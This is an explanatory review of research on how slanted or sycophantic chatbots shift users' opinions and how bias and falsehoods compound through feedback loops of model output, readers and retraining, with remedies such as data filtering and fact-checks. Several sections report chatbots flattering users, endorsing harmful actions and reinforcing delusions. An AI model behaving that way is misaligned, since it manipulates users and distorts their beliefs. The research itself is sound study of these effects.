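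In the second task, people played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the model their first plan, discussed it and then made a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about 8 points the other way. These are the changes between the first and final plans, without subtracting the control group's changes, though most of the shifts were also statistically significant compared with the control group. Almost half the participants asked the model how it would spend the money, so they were more open to its advice than in the first task.

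Fisher and colleagues then used GPT-4 to label the techniques in the models' arguments. All three versions used much the same ones, such as appeals to values and authority, but their themes differed. The conservative model's arguments focused on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's focused on fairness and vulnerable residents.

Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Noticing a slant may still help. Only about 100 people noticed it, and because they judged the model after the conversation, they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

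The study also reports that people who knew more about AI were less affected, and suggests AI education as a remedy, but the evidence is weak. People rated their own knowledge, and the difference was clearly significant only for Democrats on conservative topics. With two parties, two kinds of topic and four budget items, there were about a dozen chances to find such a result. The researchers also describe adding AI knowledge to their analysis as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable people's opinions moved differently overall. To show that knowledge protects people, they would have to test whether slanted models, compared with neutral ones, moved opinions less among those who knew more.

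### Slanted writing help

Autocomplete can influence people without any conversation. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. The suggestions changed the opinions in the posts, according to 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Most people didn't notice the assistant's bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, one of the researchers, said that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

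Naaman, Cornell doctoral student Sterling Williams-Ceci and their colleagues later tested this on more than 2,500 people and across more political subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant offered to complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that Williams-Ceci was concerned that such suggestions already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

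On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is almost an eighth of the scale, in the same range as the shifts in Hackenburg's conversations, although opinions on a five-point and a hundred-point scale aren't strictly comparable. About three quarters of people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like those chatbots already carry didn't prevent the shift.

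Views shifted toward the assistant's even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they aren't a random group, but the result suggests that reading a slanted sentence can be enough to change someone's view. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen. Someone who rejects a sentence about the constitution has still spent time thinking about the constitution, and perhaps not about the victims of crime. Naaman says he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help.

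He also warns that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to swing an election. But the experiment measured opinions on single issues right after people wrote about them, and many people vote for candidates they disagree with on an issue such as the death penalty.

In the feedback loop, slanted suggestions can skew new text both by changing what writers believe and by supplying sentences that writers accept.

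### Agreement and certainty

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with each user, so it may leave the average opinion unchanged even if it drives people further apart. Researchers therefore measure how extreme opinions are and how certain people feel, as well as which way opinions move.

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 Americans talked with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. After short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the challenging one was highly biased.

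The third experiment separated a sycophantic chatbot's praise for a user's opinion from the facts it supplies to support that opinion. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making users' views more extreme and more certain, while the praise mainly made the conversation enjoyable. This fits Hackenburg's finding that information persuades. A developer who removes the praise but leaves the one-sided facts will therefore have a less pleasant chatbot with much the same effect on opinions.

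These chatbots, however, had instructions to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that in Rathje's experiments, standard models without such instructions had no effect on political attitudes. To test whether ordinary sycophancy affects decisions, they gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger or supporting a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or decided without a chatbot.

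The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it. It still narrowed the gap between people who had leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with having no chatbot. The more sycophantic version was less effective at narrowing the gap, but didn't widen it. In a survey of 249 experts, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

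The likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot mentioned things people hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It also raised their confidence by about the same amount, whether or not the task had a correct answer. The extra confidence may be justified when an answer improves, but on matters of taste or values, nobody can check whether it has.

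One way to tell whether people's confidence is deserved is to give them a puzzle with a known solution. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) does this with 557 people who try to discover a hidden rule. Some get feedback that confirms their guesses, some get feedback that can prove them wrong, and some talk to an ordinary GPT model. The researchers record whether each person finds the rule and how sure they become, even if they never find it.

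Rathje's participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that disagreed with them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. These results can both be true if people like some agreement but not too much. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, which suggests that companies are already close to the amount users like.

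Conlon and Schwardmann's result is good news about polarisation, but it provides little evidence about slant. If one group starts at 30 points and another at 70, and a slanted chatbot moves them to 60 and 75, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15. This would count as a success in the experiment, although the average opinion has risen from 50 to 67.5. The measure can't distinguish a chatbot that brings everyone closer to the truth from one that brings everyone closer to its own slant, except in tasks with a correct answer, few of which resemble a dispute over disinformation.

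Sycophancy may do more harm in private life. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or other harm. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic conversation made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments compared the sycophantic AI with one that opposed the user, so they don't show whether people would have done better without a chatbot.

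### Are models better persuaders than people?

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Models may still be persuasive, since on average they did about as well as people, and people can be persuasive. Results also varied widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. They suggest that the model, the subject and the type of conversation together explain most of it, but none of these factors was significant by itself, and with only 12 results, several factors together can appear to explain a lot by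 luck.

The meta-analysis is also somewhat dated. Its search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 results come from single messages, mostly written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it provides little evidence about long conversations with recent models. Even if those models are still only as persuasive as people, one chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, which no campaign has enough volunteers to do.

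### From a survey to everyday life

Persuasion experiments pay people to engage with the model. Fisher's participants had to send it at least three messages. Hackenburg's could stop after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would often choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot in their own time.

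People may also move less on questions they know well. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is less than half the average shift in Hackenburg's experiments, which included many issues that people rarely think about.

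The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. Some of the lost shift may never have been a real change of mind, since people who have just heard an argument may feel they ought to give it some credit. The shift that remained is harder to explain this way, and it is large for a conversation of a few minutes.

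These figures allow a rough guess at how much a chatbot's answers change beliefs. If a reader starts at 45 points and the chatbot argues for 100, a shift of 9.4 points covers 17% of the distance. If two fifths of that shift lasts, about 7% remains after a month. The worked example in the first section assumed that readers take on half of a skew, much more than one conversation seems to achieve. But people who use a chatbot every day could meet the same slant hundreds of times, and none of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. The guess also assumes that people respond to a mild slant in the same proportion as to open persuasion. They may respond more, because a mild slant gives them less reason to resist.

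Some researchers use language models in place of human participants. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis from Eindhoven, had models with invented biographies argue with other models that played sceptics, and measured how far the sceptics' answers moved. Roy says human sceptics would have been ideal, but cites a lack of time and resources. Roy presumes that models roughly match human beliefs because they learnt from human text. Such a test can't show how readers will react, only which models change their output most easily when another model argues with them. Presuming how people respond is a poor substitute for asking them, since even the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey mostly got the direction of the effect wrong.

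## Testing whether bias compounds from round to round

In a feedback loop, the output of one round makes the next round's output more biased than it would otherwise have been. A model can pass on a bias, and even exaggerate it, without forming such a loop. To test for one, researchers run several rounds, feed each round's output into the next, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run in which they don't feed the output back.

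Testing whether bias compounds requires a comparison run in which one round's output doesn't feed into the next, because a bias can grow for other reasons. A model that keeps training on the same few texts will change even if it wrote none of them, and people get better or more careless as they repeat a task. If the bias grows just as fast in the comparison run, the loop isn't the cause.

The comparison also gives an estimate of the loop strength, g. When g is 0.5 and 1 point of new skew arrives every round, the skew is 1 point, then 1.5, then 1.75. With the return path cut, it stays at 1. Dividing the second-round gap of 0.5 by the 1 point of inflow gives g, and each later increase is half the one before. Shrinking increases mean that the skew will level off, so an experiment needs at least three rounds to show whether a bias is growing without limit. It also needs precise measurements,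 because the increase from round four to round five is only 0.06 points in this example.

A chain of rounds counts as one observation, however many texts or people it contains, because a chance result in the first round affects all the later ones. Researchers therefore need several separate chains to tell compounding bias from chance.

### People and machines

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tracked a small bias from people to a machine and back. The experiments had 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

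The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new sets. Then 50 other people did the task 300 times with the network's help. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The table counts only the answers they gave before seeing the network's, so it shows what they had learnt from earlier trials rather than what they copied.

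| Who answered | "More sad" answers | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 3.1 points |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% | 15.3 |
| New people, before using the network | 49.9% | −0.1 |
| New people, first 50 trials with it | 50.7% | 0.7 |
| New people, last 50 trials with it | 61.4% | 11.4 |

In a human-only chain, people replaced the network. They studied the first group's answers, then judged new sets and chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not clearly more than the first group. Another 50 people chose it 50.6% of the time before seeing the second group's answers and 51.5% once they saw them, and the share didn't grow over time.

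The network had more influence partly because it was more biased and partly because people deferred to it. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% when another person's answer differed. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, or people's answers as an AI's, the bias still grew, but only to about 55%.

Noise in the training answers explains why the network exaggerated. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", it kept a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point lean, it chose "more sad" every time. A network that can't predict the answers from the pictures does best by always giving the more common one, as in Taori and Hashimoto's nurse example. If language models behave similarly, a slight lean in their training text will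 grow most on subjects where the text is inconsistent.

Dividing each bias in the table by the one before it gives the strength of two links. The network multiplied the first group's bias by about 5, and by the end the new people had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias. Multiplying the two strengths gives 3.7, far above the threshold of 1, so another round or two would push the bias close to its maximum. But this prediction is extrapolated from a single pass, because Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the later answers in their main experiment.

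The link from machine to people was also much weaker in another task, in which people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated this by 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. In a longer version with other participants, estimates rose by 5 points. The link therefore had a strength of 0.08 to 0.2, compared with 0.75 for the faces.

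People learnt from accurate advice too. An algorithm that always gave the right percentage of dots reduced their average error by 1.5 points, from 15.0 to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in the longer version. The accurate and biased algorithms influenced people about equally, but people believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. The influence that spreads errors can therefore also spread corrections, which is necessary for reversing the loop.

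None of these systems was a language model. The dot algorithms followed fixed rules, and a third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

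*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that more closely resemble using a chatbot. In them, 782 people chose character traits that seemed to fit strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's advice. Without advice, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female ones for women. Advice that matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, while advice that contradicted them reversed it, so that people chose more stereotypically female traits for men than for women.

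The direction changed because the researchers changed the content of the advice. In the first two experiments, they highlighted traits they had selected in advance. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person using traits the researchers supplied. People moved towards the advice whether it reinforced stereotypes or countered them. For the whole loop to reverse, a model that had learned from stereotyped text would have to produce advice that counters stereotypes on its own. The experiments didn't test whether a model would do this, and they stopped after one pass.

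Advice that contradicted stereotypes seemed to have less effect. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46% of the advice's bias when it matched stereotypes and 29% when it contradicted them. At least part of this gap arises because the measure records people's final choices, not how far the advice moved them, so their initial stereotypes raise the first figure and lower the second. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, no longer clearly different. Compared with bare traits, the descriptions made contrary advice more persuasive but had no clear effect on advice that matched stereotypes.

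Neutral advice removed people's stereotyping in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5's wording was less constrained.

### Models that learn from their own text

Researchers can run many more rounds if they leave people out and train each model on text generated by the previous one. The best-known result is model collapse, in which later models lose rare words and facts and may end up producing repetitive nonsense. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether slant also grows in this process and whether it can grow without collapse.

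The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. After training on these, GPT-2 wrote a replacement for each article by continuing short passages from it. They trained the next generation of the model on the replacements and repeated this for ten generations. A separate program, trained on ratings of news outlets, classified each article's slant.

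Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Training on the balanced human articles raised the share to 53.7%, and training on the model's own text raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation, after which it levelled off.

The centrist share stayed at about 35% throughout, so by the sixth generation there can have been hardly any left-leaning articles. The right-leaning share may have stopped growing because there were so few left to replace, rather than because the loop was weak enough to settle.

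The text also got worse, and by the tenth generation it was largely incoherent. Yet perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved over the generations because repetitive text is easy to predict. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed the collapse.

Slant and collapse can have separate causes. Collapse happens mainly because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's text, and later models lose whatever that sample misses. Slant can grow even with unlimited text if training strengthens a tendency the model already has. Suppose half of all articles lean right and a model learns these 1.2 times as readily as the others. Its own articles will lean right 55% of the time. If each later model has the same tendency, the share rises to 59% in the second round, 71% in the fifth and 86% in the tenth, and every article can still be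 fluent.

In an early version of the paper, Wang and colleagues showed this with a simulation. They repeatedly estimated a statistical curve, each time from data drawn from the previous estimate. When they gave extra weight to values that were likely under an initial, biased curve, the estimates drifted towards that bias. Without the weights, the estimates stayed where they were with the same amount of data.

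The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. Wang and colleagues looked for units in the network whose weights changed together with its slant or its text quality. Of 9,216 units, 3,243 tracked slant, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 360 units by chance, so the result is consistent with slant and quality changing for separate reasons. But these are only correlations, and they don't show that the units produce the slant.

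They also tried three remedies:

- Overfitting means training for longer, so that each model reproduces its training text more closely. It slowed the growth of slant in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text even worse.
- Preservation puts a random 10% of the human articles back into every round. The text kept its quality, and 41.9% of the articles leaned right in the tenth generation.
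- Accumulation trains each model on all the earlier text as well as the new text. It also preserved quality, and the right-leaning share was 42.7%.

Preservation and accumulation brought the slant below its starting value of 53.7%, but not down to the one third found in the human articles. The early version of the paper concluded that the two remedies dealt with both collapse and slant. The researchers then added a second experiment, in which all the human articles came from centrist outlets. Preservation again prevented collapse, but the centrist share of GPT-2's articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The published version therefore concludes that slant can keep growing after collapse is controlled.

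This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Every human article in it had a centrist label, so even at 88.2% the model was less uniformly centrist than its source. The later generations may just have learnt the source's slant more fully. Wang and colleagues note that bringing back human text reinforces a bias if that text is biased, so developers can rely on human text to protect against slant only as far as the text is balanced.

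The researchers trained only one chain for each of the six conditions, so luck could have affected any of them. Their classifier was trained on normal journalism and may be unreliable on degraded text. It rated one repetitive article about Donald Trump's immigration policy as almost certainly centrist, but the researchers saw a shift to the right in it. They also did not run a comparison in which GPT-2 continued training on human articles alone for ten rounds.

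Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did include that comparison, but for gender bias instead of political bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies and tested how well it recognised people's occupations. The table gives the typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women, in percentage points, across 28 occupations.

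| Training after the human biographies | Start | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Own text with human openings, same model continues | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Own text from examples, same model continues | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Own text with human openings, restart every round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
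| Own text from examples, restart every round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Repeated training on human text didn't increase the gap, so the model's own text caused the rise. Most of the rise came in the first round, when the gap, averaged over the four series with the model's own text, went from 13.2 to 16.5. By the fifth round it had reached only 17.4. If the loop formula applied, that pattern would imply a g of around 0.2. But the gap jumped by 3 or 4 points between some neighbouring rounds, so this estimate could be far off.

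Bias compounded more visibly in one series, which ended at 19.4. In another, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting value, but by then the model scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the same as guessing, and was also worse at recognising occupations. The fall was not a recovery, because a model can look fairer when it makes more mistakes about everyone.

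Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before quality falls, which would make it an early warning. This held in the first round, when the gap widened while the knowledge score hardly changed. Later, the knowledge score fell from 42% to 35% after four extra rounds with human text alone, nearly as much as in the series that ended at 19.4, where it fell to 34%. So the loss of knowledge in that series came mostly from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, with little added by the model's own text.

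### Loops without new training

A loop can also run through what models read, as it can with retrieval.

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports a simulation of a related loop, in which a model's judgments affect which claims it sees next. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 to be slightly more lenient towards false claims with a certain framing, such as an appeal to authority. Each version then judged 100 claims in a row as true or false. If it accepted a claim, the next came from the five most similar claims remaining, and if it rejected the claim, the next was chosen at random. In runs without this feedback, the researchers chose every claim at random.

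The researchers scored each run by how much probability the model gave to the right answers, with 0 as a perfect score. With feedback, the lenient versions scored 8 to 19 points worse than an ordinary version, compared with 1 to 5 points worse without it. So small differences in judgment grew because they affected later input. They left out a version fine-tuned on emotional framing because it hadn't become more lenient.

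One rule of the simulation accounts for some of the effect. After a model accepted a false claim, it got only false claims until it next rejected one, so leniency led to harder questions. The ordinary version also did 18 points worse with feedback. Even at the start, the model was only about 54% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The simulation resembles a feed that recommends more of what a user believes, so its results apply less to models that write text for one another.

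*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to following a falsehood round the loop. The experiment used four current models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, and 12 facts, each with a false variant such as the wrong location for a NASA briefing. For every fact and model, two AI writers each produced one news-style article per round for five rounds.

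Each writer had twelve items to work from. Six stated the false variant, two stated the true one and two gave shared context. From the third round on, the last two items were articles from the previous round in one arm, and outside texts of the same length, three quarters of them false, in the other. Using outside texts stopped one round's articles from feeding into the next without changing how much the writers read or the other ten items.

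By the fifth round, returning the articles had raised the share that contained the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points and lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.3 points. Each arm had 96 articles in that round, so these differences amount to seven and eight articles, and they varied between facts and models.

The two results are compatible because an article can repeat a claim without endorsing it. A writer may report, for example, that accounts differ on where the briefing took place. An auditor who counts only endorsements will record an improvement, but the next writer still gets the false detail, along with a suggestion that the matter is open. Fewer articles can therefore endorse a falsehood while more repeat it, and a single g can't describe both changes.

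Liu then removed the false detail from the models' returned articles but kept the true account and the mention of a dispute. This barely changed what the next writers wrote, probably because six outside items still stated the falsehood. The result might be different in a data void, where a model's article may be one of very few sources.

### One user and one chatbot

A loop can also form inside a single conversation, because a chatbot reads the conversation so far before it writes each reply. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs this way. For example, a user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. The user takes the elaboration as confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly, and the chatbot adapts to the firmer version. Dohnány and colleagues think people with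 mental illness are most at risk, because they may be isolated and find it harder to check a belief against reality.

They point to reports of delusional thinking, violence and suicide among chatbot users. These reports can't show how common the problem is, or what would have happened without the chatbot. In the sycophancy experiments by Rathje's and Cheng's teams, a chatbot's agreement made people more certain, which supports one step of the account, but the experiments didn't follow a belief as it grew over weeks.

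The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* also cites Glickman and Sharot as evidence for this kind of feedback. But their network never adapted to the person using it, so only the person's bias could grow. To test the whole loop, researchers could compare an ordinary chatbot with one that receives each conversation with the user's opinions removed. If beliefs grew equally extreme with both, the chatbot's adaptation to the user would not be the cause.

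### From small models to the open web

The retraining experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters and little or no post-training. This could bias the results in either direction. A larger model may pick up a faint slant more easily and amplify it, but it has also learned more facts that contradict the slant, and its developer corrects some of its answers.

Most of these experiments also replaced the training text in every round, which developers don't do. Human text from before chatbots still exists, and people keep writing. For GPT-2, putting back 10% of the human articles was enough to prevent collapse and reduce the slant. Developers also often train new models from scratch, which is closer to the series in which Proskurina and colleagues restarted the model every round. In those series, bias clearly jumped at first, then grew little or not at all. Both points suggest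 that runaway growth from retraining alone is unlikely, but a moderate, lasting increase is plausible.

However, the experiments leave out the step in which people choose which answers to publish. Wang and colleagues cite research on image generators in which users helped maintain quality by selecting good pictures. If people who post chatbot answers likewise discard the nonsense, they will keep the obvious signs of collapse off the web but let fluent, slanted answers through. They may even prefer slanted answers that match their own views.

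It is also unclear how much a model will use what it learns in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same knowledge, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models given matching truthful training. A test based on direct questions could therefore greatly overestimate how much a falsehood affects a model's other work.

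Some kinds of misleading content survive training better than others. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The models sometimes dropped the inflated number but still generated text saying that police had arrested people for arson. The misleading wording led to this claim even when the researchers kept the number in the training posts at 24. An experimenter who tracked only the number would have concluded that the falsehood had disappeared.

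No study seems to have followed a falsehood through all four links of the loop. Liu didn't retrain the models or include human readers, Wang and Proskurina didn't include readers either, and Glickman and Sharot stopped before the second network.

A complete test would be feasible on a small scale. Researchers could invent a harmless false claim about an imaginary town and train a small model on text that contains it. People would then question the model and write posts about the town, and the researchers would train the next model on those posts. In the comparison chains, the next model would train on posts by people who had used a model that had never seen the claim. Ten chains of each kind, with five rounds and 20 writers per round, would need 2,000 people, not many more than Glickman and Sharot recruited.

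Only developers could run a similar test on a real chatbot. They could search new web pages for passages that match the chatbot's logged answers, then train one version of the next model with those pages and one without. Comparing the two would measure the effect of pasted answers, but not the effect of beliefs that readers took from the chatbot and wrote in their own words.

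## Repairing the text that models learn from

Developers who assemble training text can remove propaganda, add more reliable text, or label falsehoods so that a model learns to reject them. They can also try to identify and exclude text that earlier models wrote. Removing text can only weaken the loop, but adding corrections could reverse it.

### Removing propaganda

Tilde, a Latvian company, has published the rules it used to filter Russian state propaganda from the training text of a model for 34 European languages. According to its paper, *TildeOpen LLM*, the company started with public web collections such as CulturaX and FineWeb 2. It first dropped every page from blocklisted websites, including sites that authorities such as Latvia's media regulator ban for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde used a program to sort the documents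 into 200 topics by which words tend to occur together. It then removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The topic filter removes documents because of their subject, whatever they say about it. An exiled Russian newspaper's report on the killings in Bucha uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's denial, so the filter probably removes both. Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Saiga, the Russian-oriented model in their audit, rejected Kremlin narratives because its Russian training text contained so many arguments against them. If they are right, a filter like Tilde's removes some of the text that helps a model reject propaganda, along with the propaganda itself. Tilde's benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they can't show whether answers about Russia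 or Ukraine got better or worse.

Filtering by outlet is more precise, but the share of text it removes depends on the language. In the collections that Li and colleagues examined, a developer who dropped all state-controlled outlets would lose 0.1% of the Chinese pages and at least 10% of the Uyghur ones. Developers have little text to spare in small languages, and Tilde repeated its text in some of them up to 2.5 times to make up for the shortage.

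An outlet filter also misses copies on sites it doesn't block. In Waight and colleagues' study, only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state text came from known government or news sites. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this if it happens after the outlet filter, as it did at Tilde. Suppose a government script appears on one blocked site and 20 unblocked ones. The outlet filter removes the blocked site's copy, and the duplicate filter cuts the other 20 down to one, which stays in the training text.

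A developer could instead keep the blocked pages as a reference collection and delete matching passages wherever they occur, using the kind of text matching that Waight's team used. This would miss reworded copies, and it would also delete quotations in news reports and fact-checks unless the program ignored short matches. To find out whether the filtering is worthwhile, the developer could train two small models, one with the matching passages and one without, and compare their answers to the same questions.

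### Adding fact-checks

Adding reliable text where it is scarce may help more than removing falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

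*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports on 2,268 responses from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true. The models rejected fact-checked fabrications in 93% of responses and the others in 76%.

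These percentages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63 fabrications, so the comparison has far fewer independent cases than its 2,268 responses. The 17-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be about twice its standard error even if all 36 responses about each fabrication had agreed.

Selection is a more serious problem, because fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have spread widely. Journalists and governments also deny those stories, so the models may have learnt the truth from other pages. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that models repeated the specific vocabulary of corrections if these were published before training ended, which suggests that the fact-checks themselves had an effect. A fact-checking organisation with more stories than it can check could test this properly by choosing at random which ones to debunk,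 then comparing later models' answers about the debunked stories with their answers about the rest.

If fact-checks account for the whole gap, debunking the other 45 or so fabrications would have raised the overall rejection rate from 81% to 93%. That would take little writing compared with the Pravda network's millions of articles. The researchers argue that even one fact-check can move a model from hedging to outright rejection.

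One article may also help in several languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asked a chatbot about a conspiracy theory that someone had debunked only in Turkish, and the chatbot found the article and relayed its content. Retrieval like this works faster than training because it doesn't require a new model. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models' accuracy in judging claims more than tripled when researchers supplied relevant summaries of fact-checks with each claim. Those summaries could often have given away the answer, though, so the result is closer to the best case than to everyday use.

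Without such help, a chatbot may not use a fact-check even when one exists. After Full Fact published an article on AI-generated images of Earth, it asked several chatbots about the images again. Grok and one Gemini model now used the article and correctly said the images weren't real, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

Correcting a model after it has learnt a falsehood may also repair less than it appears to in an audit. When Tian and Rizoiu gave their misinformed models truthful documents about capital cities, the models again answered direct questions correctly, but their choices in the card game didn't recover. Preventing a model from learning a falsehood may therefore work better than correcting it later, but a developer can do that only for falsehoods that someone has already identified.

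### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

Publishers of reliable news also affect what models learn when they put articles behind a paywall or block the crawlers that collect training text. Governments that want their message to spread have no reason to do either. Suppose eight independent outlets and two state-run ones each publish an article on a story. If six of the independent outlets block the crawlers, the state-run share of the collected articles rises from 20% to 50%, even though the state has published nothing new.

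Li and colleagues found a shift of this kind in English state media since 2024, as independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers and government-controlled ones continued to allow them. Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, argues that misinformation sites are often the only news sources that AI models can access. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which sells data to AI companies. Outsiders can't easily check how often his claim holds, because developers such as Anthropic also use licensed collections. Developers who can't afford licences and rely on public collections are probably worst affected.

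A publisher that opens its archive risks losing readers to chatbots that repeat its reporting for free. It could keep most articles closed and let anyone collect only its fact-checks, or a short factual summary of each major story. If Wack's team is right about how much a single fact-check can do, this would provide much of the benefit of opening the archive with far less risk of losing readers. Someone would still have to pay for the reporting behind the summaries.

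### Teaching with labelled falsehoods

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately training models on labelled falsehoods. They argue that models learn how misinformation sounds as well as what it claims. A question such as "When did the government admit the cover-up?" assumes a cover-up, and the sentence "Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased" implies a cause without stating one. Deleting false claims leaves these patterns in the rest of the text, and a model that has never seen a falsehood hasn't learnt to reject it.

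Their method, which they call model immunization, has five steps:

1. Developers collect claims that fact-checkers have debunked and generate further falsehoods of kinds the collection lacks.
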